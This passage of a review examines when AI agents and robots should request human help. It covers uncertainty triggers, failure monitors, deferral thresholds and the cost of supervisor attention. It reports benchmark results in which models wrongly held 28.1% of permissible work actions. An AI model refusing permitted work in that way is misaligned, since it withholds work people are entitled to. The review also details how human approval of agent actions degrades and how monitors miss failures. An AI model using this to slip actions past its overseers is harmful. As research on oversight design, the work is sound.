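| Conformal threshold on entropy | 82% | 32% | 75% | 45% |

The conformal threshold met its target in the familiar arrangements, but did so by requesting help very often. The published accuracies imply that about 27% of steps there needed help, so about 27% of requests made at random would have been justified, compared with 32% of the threshold's requests. In the changed arrangements, about 43% of steps needed help and 45% of the threshold's requests were justified. A single entropy score therefore contained almost no information about which steps needed a human, while the pattern of uncertainty across the tokens contained a good deal.

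When the scene changed, the network trained on step labels still lost much of its sensitivity and missed 57% of the steps that needed help. A supervisor would be most useful in these conditions.

Karli and colleagues also measured how early the requests came. Runs lasted about 15 steps. In failed runs, the first request came on average at step 5.6 with the network trained on step labels, 6.9 with a conformal threshold calibrated on run outcomes, and 7.9 with the network trained on outcomes. The earliest trigger also interrupted successful runs most often, at 0.7 requests per run compared with 0.5 and 0.1 for the other two. These figures don't show whether the requests came before the mistakes, because a step counts as needing help whenever the robot isn't making progress, including every step after it has knocked the carrot out of reach.

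### Alarms from the robot's internal state

Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) tested the margin itself in *SentryVLA*, measuring it as the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens. They compared it with other warning scores on 600 simulated object-moving runs for each of two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀. Given a failed run and a successful run picked at random, the margin identified the failed one 81% of the time for OpenVLA-OFT but 50% of the time for π₀, which is no better than guessing.

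Both models produce continuous movements instead of choosing from a list of tokens, so a token margin measures their decisions only indirectly. The same problem applies to any robot controlled this way. The OpenVLA-OFT figure is also based on only 26 failures.

Their own monitor ignores the choice of action. It records the model's internal state, z, just before the model produces a movement, and calculates its distance from the states in demonstrations or successful runs:

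distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the average of the recorded states, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average. The monitor identified the failed run in 86% of pairs for OpenVLA-OFT and 92% for π₀.

At one threshold, the monitor flagged 156 of π₀'s 259 failed runs and 3 of its 341 successful ones. The flagged runs included all 65 in which the robot reached an unsafe state. The monitor missed 40% of the failures, and Lyu and colleagues note that it can miss a failure whose internal states resemble those of a normal run.

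The monitor's performance also depended heavily on the tasks. Another test used a different set of 500 runs for each of four task collections, with some tasks held back for testing. On the held-back tasks, the figure was 97% for the collection described above and 71%, 60% and 58% for the other three. An engineer who had tested only the first collection would have greatly overestimated how well the monitor performed on the others.

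On a physical arm, the monitor identified the failed run in 91% of pairs, based on 240 runs. The researchers also gave the arm tasks at the edge of its reach. Without the monitor, the robot's built-in protective stop activated in all 20 trials. With the monitor, the arm halted early in 16 of 20 trials and made a protective stop in the other 4. This is the clearest case here of an alarm coming before the failure, though the researchers had set up that one type of failure in advance.

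Some mistakes could be avoided without a supervisor. π₀ can propose several movements for the same situation, and Lyu and colleagues trained a second network to predict how far each would be from an expert's movement. Using these predictions to choose among ten proposals raised the success rate from 56% to 73% over 300 simulated runs. The spread among the proposals, which resembles ensemble disagreement, was a weak warning sign. When a failed run was paired with a successful one, the spread identified the failed run in 70% of pairs in one task collection and in 51% to 62% in the others.

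### How early is early enough?

Most tests of failure detectors count an alarm as correct if it comes at any time during a failed run, even after the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. A language model marked when each failure became apparent in videos of the runs, and an alarm counted only if it came at or before that moment. The dataset contains 3,180 annotated runs.

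Earlier detectors learned from the whole of each failed run, including the part after the mistake, so they mostly learned to recognize failures that had already happened. The new detector, VLA-TuG, learns only from the part before the failure. It processes the robot's internal states in sequence, so it can pick up a trend over several steps.

The researchers measured the share of failures caught in time at each false-alarm rate from 0 to 40%, then averaged the results. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of each run would score 20%.

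| Tasks | VLA-TuG | Best-known earlier detector (SAFE-LSTM) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, seen in training | 67–75% | 63–76% |
| Simulated, new | 39–48% | 30–51% |
| Physical robot, seen in training | 48% | 45% |
| Physical robot, new | 26% | 25% |

Even a detector designed for early warning did only slightly better than guessing on new tasks with a physical robot. Detectors based on inconsistencies in the planned movements scored between 14% and 45% on new simulated tasks. This measure also counts an alarm at the moment of failure as early, so even the better scores don't guarantee that a person had time to respond.

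False alarms matter more as robots improve. Let r be the share of runs that fail, D the share of failures that a trigger flags, and F the share of successful runs that it flags. The share of its alarms that are right is then

rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

Podolinsky and colleagues use limits on D and F in this formula to calculate the minimum share of alarms that are right. In the test of the monitor in *SentryVLA*, D was 60%, F was 0.9% and 43% of runs failed, so 98% of alarms were right. If only 1% of runs failed and D and F stayed the same, 41% of alarms would be right. If 5% of runs failed and a trigger had the same D but an illustrative F of 20%, about 14% of its alarms would be right.

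Podolinsky and colleagues also set thresholds to meet both a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection. Their method gives no threshold if it finds none that passes a statistical test, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limit. In the remaining experiments, the thresholds always met both requirements on familiar tasks, but they met the false-alarm limit on new tasks in 40% to 86% of those experiments. A conformal method that always gave a threshold met the false-alarm limit on new tasks in at most 21% of experiments.

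### What the detectors need to learn from

The robot's internal state contains more information than its final scores. A detector that reads this state can distinguish two situations with the same margin if one resembles hundreds of successful runs and the other resembles none. It can also learn that a particular sequence of states tends to end in a missed grasp, even if the robot is equally confident at each step.

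It cannot find information that the network has discarded, though. A detector attached to the CoinRun agent would have had the same difficulty with the coin as the score triggers did, and would have needed its own view of the scene.

Most of these detectors also need examples of failure, which are scarce when a robot performs well. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) had 436 successful runs and only 16 failures to train a detector for π₀ on one set of simulated tasks. They collected more runs by adding distracting objects to the scene or rewording the instruction. This added 72 successes and 15 failures, and the training data now included some of the changes the detector might encounter later.

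The extra runs improved detection in simulation and on a physical arm, but the results for π₀ on the physical arm were still poor. The researchers measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. Averaged over a range of thresholds, the original detector scored 0.41 and the improved one 0.54. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, and no detector beat that at any threshold tested. This is partly because the robot failed so often, with the 0.73 implying failures in about 58% of the test runs. A robot that unreliable needs continuous supervision, so a trigger would add little.

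Adding more kinds of variation didn't always help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled every change they had tried, including different lighting and textures, the detector generally did worse than with only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

Some labels are harder to get than others. Karli and colleagues needed an expert to judge every step, and they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. Podolinsky and colleagues had a language model annotate the videos for about one cent per failed run. The monitor in *SentryVLA* can learn what is normal from successful runs alone and set its threshold at a high percentile of their distances, though labelled failures allow a better-informed choice of threshold.

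### From simulated experts to people

The CoinRun triggers would probably still have fired at the wall if a person had answered the agent's requests. The agent's scores determine when it first asks, and those scores would have been the same.

The success of random asking is less likely to carry over to human supervisors. The CoinRun expert took control for a single time step, gave a good action immediately and handed control back. Random requests on a tenth of all steps were no burden to such an expert, but they would make a person switch context every few moments. Trinh and colleagues suggest longer periods of help as a topic for future work. Their result is good evidence that the score triggers were badly timed, but it doesn't justify calling a supervisor at random.

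YRC-Bench penalizes every step of help equally, but a person's first step after an interruption takes far more effort than the tenth. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that the real burden of helping varies with the situation and that their experts may not reproduce human variability and biases. An expert trained on the test tasks rarely gives a bad answer, so their results probably overstate the value of asking for help, especially for triggers that fire often.

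A trigger that copies a supervisor's timing may also copy poor timing. Cai and colleagues assume an expert who knows the best action and always takes it. Danesh and colleagues expect people to have difficulty judging exactly when an AI agent needs help, so they chose not to use people as the standard for when to ask. If they are right, AIM would learn to ask too late from supervisors who step in too late.

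Tests of the robot-arm detectors don't need simulated experts, because researchers can compare an alarm with what the robot then did. But that comparison doesn't test whether help would have worked. When VLA-TuG raised an alarm in its demonstrations, the robot paused and a program nudged the gripper or the camera towards the target. Podolinsky and colleagues present these as examples and did not measure how often such corrections succeed. A person called to the arm would also have to work out what was about to go wrong while the gripper was still above the table and nothing was out of place yet.

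## Do language-model agents ask at the right moments?

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query, a line of code or an email. Unlike KnowNo, an agent that writes its own command has no list of options, so engineers can't calculate a margin between the best option and the runner-up. They use three substitutes: the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the agreement between repeated attempts, and the confidence the model states when asked.

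### Scoring a piece of text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a command gives the probability of the whole command, but this product shrinks as the text gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token command has a probability of 0.66 and a twelve-token command 0.28, although the model is equally sure of each token. (The numbers in these examples are illustrative.)

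Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length. The usual score is

−(1/L) Σ log pᵢ

where L is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th one. Researchers often call this score perplexity, although strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity. A higher score means more doubt.

Averaging over a whole command can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose an agent writes a twelve-token command to email a contract but can't tell which of two colleagues the user meant. The recipient's name has a probability of 0.5 and the other eleven tokens 0.99 each, so the average negative log-probability is 0.067. For a command whose twelve tokens all have a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.105. A perplexity trigger would therefore rate the email as safer, even though the agent is guessing the recipient.

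Different wordings of one action also distort the probabilities. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. Suppose an agent that handles complaints gives "refund the order" 0.35, "issue a refund" 0.25 and "decline the refund" 0.40. The most probable text declines the refund, although the two wordings that grant it total 0.60. Splitting probability between wordings can also cause a false alarm. If "refund the order" has 0.48 and "issue a refund" 0.47, the margin is only 0.01, but the agent has almost no doubt about what to do.

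Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by adjusting each option's probability for how likely the option would be in that kind of task anyway. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes another remedy, adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning. A person or another model then has to decide which wordings match. Where the task allows it, a fixed list of permitted commands avoids most of the problem.

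Repeated sampling works without token probabilities. The agent answers the same request several times, say ten, and the system groups the answers by meaning. If the agent decides to pay a refund in seven answers and declines in three, the agreement is 70%. Like an ensemble, this method multiplies the computation and can't reveal a mistake that every answer shares. Stated confidence, which the credit-application experiment used, takes less computation because the system only has to ask the model how sure it is.

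### Passing doubtful steps to a larger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) used token probabilities to decide when a small, cheap language model should pass a step to a larger one. Unlike a human helper, the larger model could read the whole history at once and was not disrupted by interruptions.

At each step, the small model writes out its reasoning and then picks one command from a list. If the command's score is above a threshold, the large model reads the history, reasons from scratch and chooses the command instead. The small model resumes at the next step.

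The researchers first tested whether to score the agent's commands or its written reasoning. They ran a small model, Qwen3-80B, through 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged 856 of the 2,411 steps to be mistakes, such as searching the same room again. When one right and one wrong step were picked at random, scores based on the command's token probabilities rated the wrong step as more doubtful 68% to 71% of the time. The figure was 60% to 68% for the same scores computed on the written reasoning, and 55% to 67% for measures based only on repeated samples of the command. The command's token probabilities took the least compute and did best, but their results were still closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to 100%.

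Piatrashyn and colleagues then set the threshold so that the small model would have asked for help about five times per calibration run. These are the success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. MiniGrid is a maze in which the agent has to fetch a key and open a door.

| | ALFWorld (400 runs) | MiniGrid (200 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
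| Help at random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Help when perplexity was high | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, the large model made only about 15% of the decisions, yet the pair did as well as the large model alone. Help at random steps produced about 70% of the improvement there and almost 80% in MiniGrid, so most of the benefit came from having a better model take some of the steps, regardless of which ones. Using perplexity to time the help beat random timing in every pairing of models, by a few percentage points in these two tests.

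The timing also resembled the CoinRun agent's requests at the wall. In ALFWorld, requests clustered late in the runs because, Piatrashyn and colleagues explain, the small model becomes more uncertain the longer a failing attempt continues. In MiniGrid, requests also clustered early, which they attribute to unfavourable starting positions. The ALFWorld agents asked only three or four times per run instead of five, because the calibration runs had included no help and each piece of help changed the steps that followed.

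### A threshold with a guarantee

ReDAct's threshold is set to produce a target number of requests, but it doesn't guarantee any level of success. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, July 2026) presents a method that guarantees limits on both. As in ReDAct, the agent defers to another model. Here, a small model on a local device defers to a larger one in the cloud.

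The method has two thresholds. One stops the small model's reasoning once a detector that reads its internal state finds that the intended action has settled. The other passes the action to the cloud if its perplexity is too high. A procedure called Learn-Then-Test chooses the pair:

1. The user sets a minimum success rate, a maximum share of deferred steps and an acceptable risk of missing either limit, such as 10%.
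2. Engineers list candidate pairs of thresholds and run the agent on calibration tasks with each pair.
3. For each pair, a statistical test calculates how likely such good results would be if the pair's true performance only just missed a limit.
4. A pair passes if that probability is below 10% divided by the number of pairs. The division keeps a bad pair from passing by luck when there are many candidates.
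5. Among the pairs that pass, the system uses the one that needs the least reasoning.

In a test on short programming problems, the required success rate was 69%. A candidate pair passed if an agent with a true success rate of 69% would do at least as well with a probability below 0.0022, a cutoff that accounted for there being 45 pairs. One pair solved 123 of 154 calibration problems and passed, with a probability of 0.0018. The small model alone solved 119, or 77%, and failed, with a probability of 0.013.

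If new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks, the chosen pair is guaranteed at least a 90% chance of meeting both limits on average over those new tasks. The table shows average results on two of the four kinds of task.

| | Arithmetic word problems | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 85.2% correct | 71.9% correct |
| Small model with both thresholds | 89.0% correct | 71.4% correct |
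| Large model alone | 90.6% correct | 81.0% correct |
| Share deferred with both thresholds | 26% | 35% |
| Small model's reasoning, alone and with thresholds | 173 and 18 tokens | 1,183 and 422 tokens |

On the programming problems, deferring a third of the cases only made up for the accuracy that the small model lost by reasoning less. The method also met the required success rates of 22% on questions that combine facts from two passages and 52% on simulated household chores. In all four tests, it was allowed to defer up to 70% of steps, far more than most human supervisors could answer.

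In the arithmetic test, only the large model was right on 147 of the 1,300 problems. A perfect trigger would have deferred just those 11% and reached 95.8% accuracy, while the actual trigger deferred more than twice that share and reached 89.0%. On another 73 problems, only the small model was right, so deferring them would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

Long reasoning made the trigger less sensitive. Farzaneh and Simeone found that when the small model was heading for a wrong answer, it became more confident in that answer as it kept reasoning. A version that always reasoned at full length deferred only 8% of the arithmetic problems and got 86.4% right.

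Replacing the cloud model with a person would create two problems. If no pair passes the test, the method has the small model always act alone, because that is sure to respect the limit on requests. A safety trigger should instead defer to the person when nobody can show that the agent is good enough. Calibration would also take a lot of the supervisor's time. The household test had 20 candidate pairs and 150 calibration tasks, which would mean up to 3,000 runs with a supervisor on call.

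### How well confidence predicts errors

Several results suggest that confidence is a weaker signal for agents than for systems that answer single questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and compared their stated confidence with a baseline that used only the current step number. Stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome better than the baseline. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks, so an engineer who checks only overall calibration could trust an agent that becomes unreliable after step 30.

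Accurate confidence at each step wouldn't be enough to determine when an agent should ask, either. Suppose an agent takes ten steps per run and is right 90% of the time at each one, as it states. Its mistakes could all fall in the same tenth of its runs, leaving 90% of runs free of mistakes, or they could be spread so that every run contains exactly one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes this point formally and argues that the useful question is whether stepping in now would change the outcome, which is close to the value of information.

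A smaller evaluation covered 2,004 decisions by two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Confidence helped identify decisions that needed review on structured questions, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge tests, but was of little use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The evaluation included only one software benchmark, and both models are well behind current models. The difference between structured questions and software problems is more reliable than the exact figures. A comparison of confidence with repeated sampling used only 110 decisions, too few to show which signal is better.

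When a model hands cases to a person, the person also has to do better than the model on those cases. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that sending low-confidence items to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. Perfect routing could have raised it by almost nine percentage points, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. But the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so low confidence did not single out those items. People working alone also did worse than the model on low-confidence items, getting 28.4% right compared with the model's 37.7%.

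### Asking about the fact that would change the plan

A doubt score can indicate that an agent should ask something, but not what to ask. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents choose their questions, using Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and records that are incomplete or out of date. An operator, simulated by a language model, has the missing facts but answers only questions about a specific vehicle, person or other object, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The operator can send at most 15 messages, and the agent knows that its first plan counts.

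An optimisation program, called a solver, works out how much each missing fact matters. It takes the planning problem with and without the fact and looks for the single plan that does best in the worse of the two cases:

regret = min over all plans of max(loss without the fact, loss with the fact)

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan nobody can carry out. A regret of 0 means that the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

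In one task, the agent schedules rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 has to be back by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which does not change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin of the first because it has the same form and sounds just as important.

A fact can also affect the result without affecting the decision. In a task about blending sweets, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the regret is 0. Learning the true price of maltose does change the best recipe, and the regret is 0.093.

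This makes Ask2Decide the closest available test of whether agents ask about what would flip their decision. A fact with positive regret moves the problem across a decision boundary, but its twin does not. An agent that asked about everything would uncover both kinds at the same rate, so only a difference between the two rates shows that an agent chose its questions well.

| Model | Questions per task | Facts uncovered that change the plan | Twins uncovered | First plans that could not be carried out |
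|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

Three of the models uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant ones. The fourth asked almost nothing. When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning.

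The small preference for useful facts disappeared on the 17 larger tasks where the solver could find the exact best plan. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there, more than its average, and uncovered 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins. The preference is also uncertain across all 43 tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol's 95% intervals overlap, running from 42% to 63% for useful facts and from 30% to 53% for twins.

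When the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice, and this feedback reduced the share of impossible plans to between 42% and 58%. GLM-5.3 Flash's share fell from 98% to 58%, even though it asked almost no questions. But correcting plans this way depends on a person noticing that the plan is wrong, and the person may not explain why. In 79 sessions with 19 human operators, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary simulated operator left it out of only 7%, so Tang and colleagues adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like the human ones.

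The main results come from one run per task with this adjusted operator, but the effect of missing information also appeared in sessions with real people. On 22 tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was impossible in 33% of those sessions, compared with 6% when the request contained every fact.

An agent with a solver could run a flip test on its own missing information. It would change one uncertain fact, solve the problem again, and ask about that fact if the best plan changed. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank questions but haven't tested this. The agent would first have to think of the possible facts, including rules that nobody wrote down. Testing facts one at a time could also mislead it. The regret for vehicle 1's deadline is 0.353 when the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 when it knows everything else. Between the same two conditions, the regret for a 25-minute limit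 on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141.

### Stopping at risky or irreversible steps

Another reason to ask is that an action is serious. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests how models handle this with 106 written scenarios in which an agent is about to do something at work, such as issue a payment or change a live system. The model sees the request, the proposed action and the available evidence, and decides whether to proceed or hold. Asking a question or requesting approval counts as holding. According to the answer key, the agent should proceed in 56 scenarios and hold in 50.

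Each scenario is meant to give enough evidence to decide. The right answer depends on whether the agent has authority, whether the evidence has resolved the risk, and whether anyone could undo the action. The researchers tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with five attempts each, and counted the majority answer.

The models allowed the action in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held it, and held it in 28.1% of the cases where they should have allowed it. They did best when the danger was obvious and the harm would be hard to reverse, and much worse when a situation looked dangerous but the evidence showed it was safe.

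In one pair of scenarios, an agent is about to send debt notices. The first involves 12,400 notices based on a method that a legal review has found unlawful, and all 30 combinations held the action. The second involves a single notice, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's records and the procedure, but 24 of the 30 still held it. Across all such pairs, the models were right on 98.5% of the scenarios based on well-known incidents, but on only 63.8% of the reversed versions.

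More reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano from 58.5% to 76.4% but lowered that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best model in the test, from 92.8% to 83.4%.

Some of these errors may be reasonable caution. When Serdar and Mertayak scored the answers against the majority view of three human raters instead of their own answer key, the gap between the well-known incidents and the reversed versions shrank from about 35 percentage points to about 4. The raters apparently also wanted to hold some of the actions that the key marked as permissible. The overall imbalance remained, with 41.1% of permissible actions wrongly held and 0.4% of unsafe ones wrongly allowed.

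The instructions probably contributed as well. They told the models to ask a human when an action was materially risky, for example because it was external, destructive, sensitive, costly or hard to reverse. Low confidence was one of the listed reasons. The researchers did not test other wordings, and the models only read descriptions of actions instead of carrying them out.

The results still show why consequence alone is a poor trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in twenty deserves a hold. At the error rates in the main results, only about 16% of the holds would be justified. But a closeness trigger would let a sufficiently confident agent send the 12,400 unlawful notices.

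Under Chow's rule, an agent with signed evidence may not need to ask about the single debt notice, although a wrongful notice would do real harm. It may still need to ask before deleting the only copy of a database, even when all the evidence is in order.

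## What does each request cost in human attention?

Chow's rule needs a cost for each request, c. Much of that cost is the supervisor's time, and much of the time goes on switching between jobs. In their work on ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues calculate the burden on a supervisor as

B = C × (L + I)

Here C is the number of times control passes to the human, L is the time lost switching to the robot and back, measured in actions, and I is the average number of actions the human takes per turn.

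Suppose, for illustration, that a robot needs 20 human actions in a shift, and that switching to human control and back takes as long as 30 actions. If the robot makes ten requests of two actions each, the burden is 10 × (30 + 2) = 320. With two requests of ten actions each, it is 2 × (30 + 10) = 80. If switching were instant, the burden would be 20 in both cases.

In the cloth-folding test, LazyDAgger gave humans longer turns than SafeDAgger, which required nine more human movements but 32 fewer context switches. The longer turns save time even if switching is quick, as long as each switch takes more than about 30% as long as one movement.

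The supervisor might spend 20 seconds switching from other work and back, and 5 seconds deciding what to do with the greasy pizza box. At an illustrative wage of one cent per second, the request costs 25 cents, of which 20 cents is for switching. A clearer photograph that halved the decision time would save only 2.5 cents.

The formula assigns the same amount of attention to every switch, but a second request takes less if it arrives while the supervisor is still at the screen. A plant could therefore set doubtful items aside and show them in batches, though only for tasks that can wait. This would reduce the attention needed without changing the trigger.

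### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues tested how ThriftyDAgger affects supervisors in a study of ten people aged 18 to 37. Each participant supervised three simulated robots threading rings over cylinders. Between requests, they played Concentration, a game of matching face-down cards. When a chime sounded, the participant switched screens, steered the robot until it no longer needed help, helped any other robots in the queue, and went back to the cards.

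Each participant tried four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each. They didn't play the card game with HG-DAgger, because they had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in. The table shows averages per session.

| Method | Human takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Time spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 s |
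| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 s |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | no game | 533 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 s |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots made about a third as many requests as with SafeDAgger and completed three times as many tasks. Participants also found nearly twice as many pairs in the card game, mostly because they had about 260 seconds to play instead of about 165. They found 7.6 pairs per free minute instead of 6.4, so fewer interruptions probably helped their concentration too, though this effect was smaller.

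Watching the robots constantly did not produce better results. Participants found it hard to keep track of three robots at once, and they rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. With SafeDAgger, they felt the robots repeatedly requested help in very similar situations.

The study is very small, although the gap between 9.2 and 3.0 completed tasks is large compared with the variation between participants. The sessions lasted about ten minutes, which is too short to show what happens when a supervisor gets tired or bored. SafeDAgger's threshold marks about 20% of situations as unsafe, while ThriftyDAgger's target was to request help at about 1% of time steps. Some of the difference in requests may therefore come from how the researchers set the thresholds rather than from what the triggers measured.

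### Most requests can be false alarms

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. Its trigger catches 80% of the errors but also fires on 10% of the correct choices. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct choices | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All choices | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

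Only 80 of the 1,070 requests, or 7.5%, concern an error. If the agent improved until only 0.1% of its decisions were wrong, and the trigger's two rates stayed the same, the trigger would still make 1,007 requests, and just 8 would concern an error. Reducing false alarms helps much more. At the agent's original error rate, a trigger that fired on 1% of correct choices instead of 10% would make 179 requests, and 45% of them would concern an error.

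*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns of the same problem with rare laboratory mistakes, such as contaminated specimens. It recommends that researchers report the number of alerts per specimen and the work of checking them, because the usual summary scores can look good even when staff would face many false alerts.

At 0.50 euros per request, the 1,070 requests cost 535 euros. If the supervisor corrects all 80 errors, the trigger saves money when each error would have cost more than about 6.70 euros.

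An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

### What repeated alarms do to attention

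These calculations assume that the supervisor examines the 1,070th request as carefully as the first, but experience in hospitals suggests that attention declines. According to *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, between 85% and 99% of alarms in intensive care are false or clinically insignificant, and the constant noise can make nurses less responsive to them. The 92.5% in the example above falls within that range. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

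*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of prescribing software's warnings about drug interactions, depending on the healthcare system. It also cites research in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more. One medical centre's software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

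A high override rate doesn't prove that people are careless, though. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, concerns a known exception, or conflicts with a justified clinical decision. Even a perfectly attentive supervisor in the example would side with the agent 92.5% of the time. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests concern real errors and count how many of those errors people catch.

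### Approval prompts in coding agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

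Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, although testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even the early rate was low, so repetition within a session can't explain most of the failures.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers' own files were also not at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual.

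If the supervisor in the earlier example caught errors at the testers' rate, the 1,070 requests would prevent about 11 errors instead of 80. An error would then have to cost about 49 euros for the trigger to pay for itself.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people engage more with an occasional large question than with a stream of small ones. It doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans, since rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach.

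Some users respond to frequent approval prompts by turning on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 reports involved prompts that didn't give people enough information to decide. For example, a prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

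Developers who carefully review an agent's code may not be as careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

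Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many dangerous actions were approved.

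Records of actual reviews show reviewers approving more and commenting less over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

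The changes stayed about the same size. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient generally. Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the pattern, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less.

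### Missing a gradual decline

People can also fail to notice that a system has become less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with a diagnostic AI whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system. Participants' average trust in the AI still fell from 3.40 to 3.03, so some may have sensed a problem without being able to identify it.

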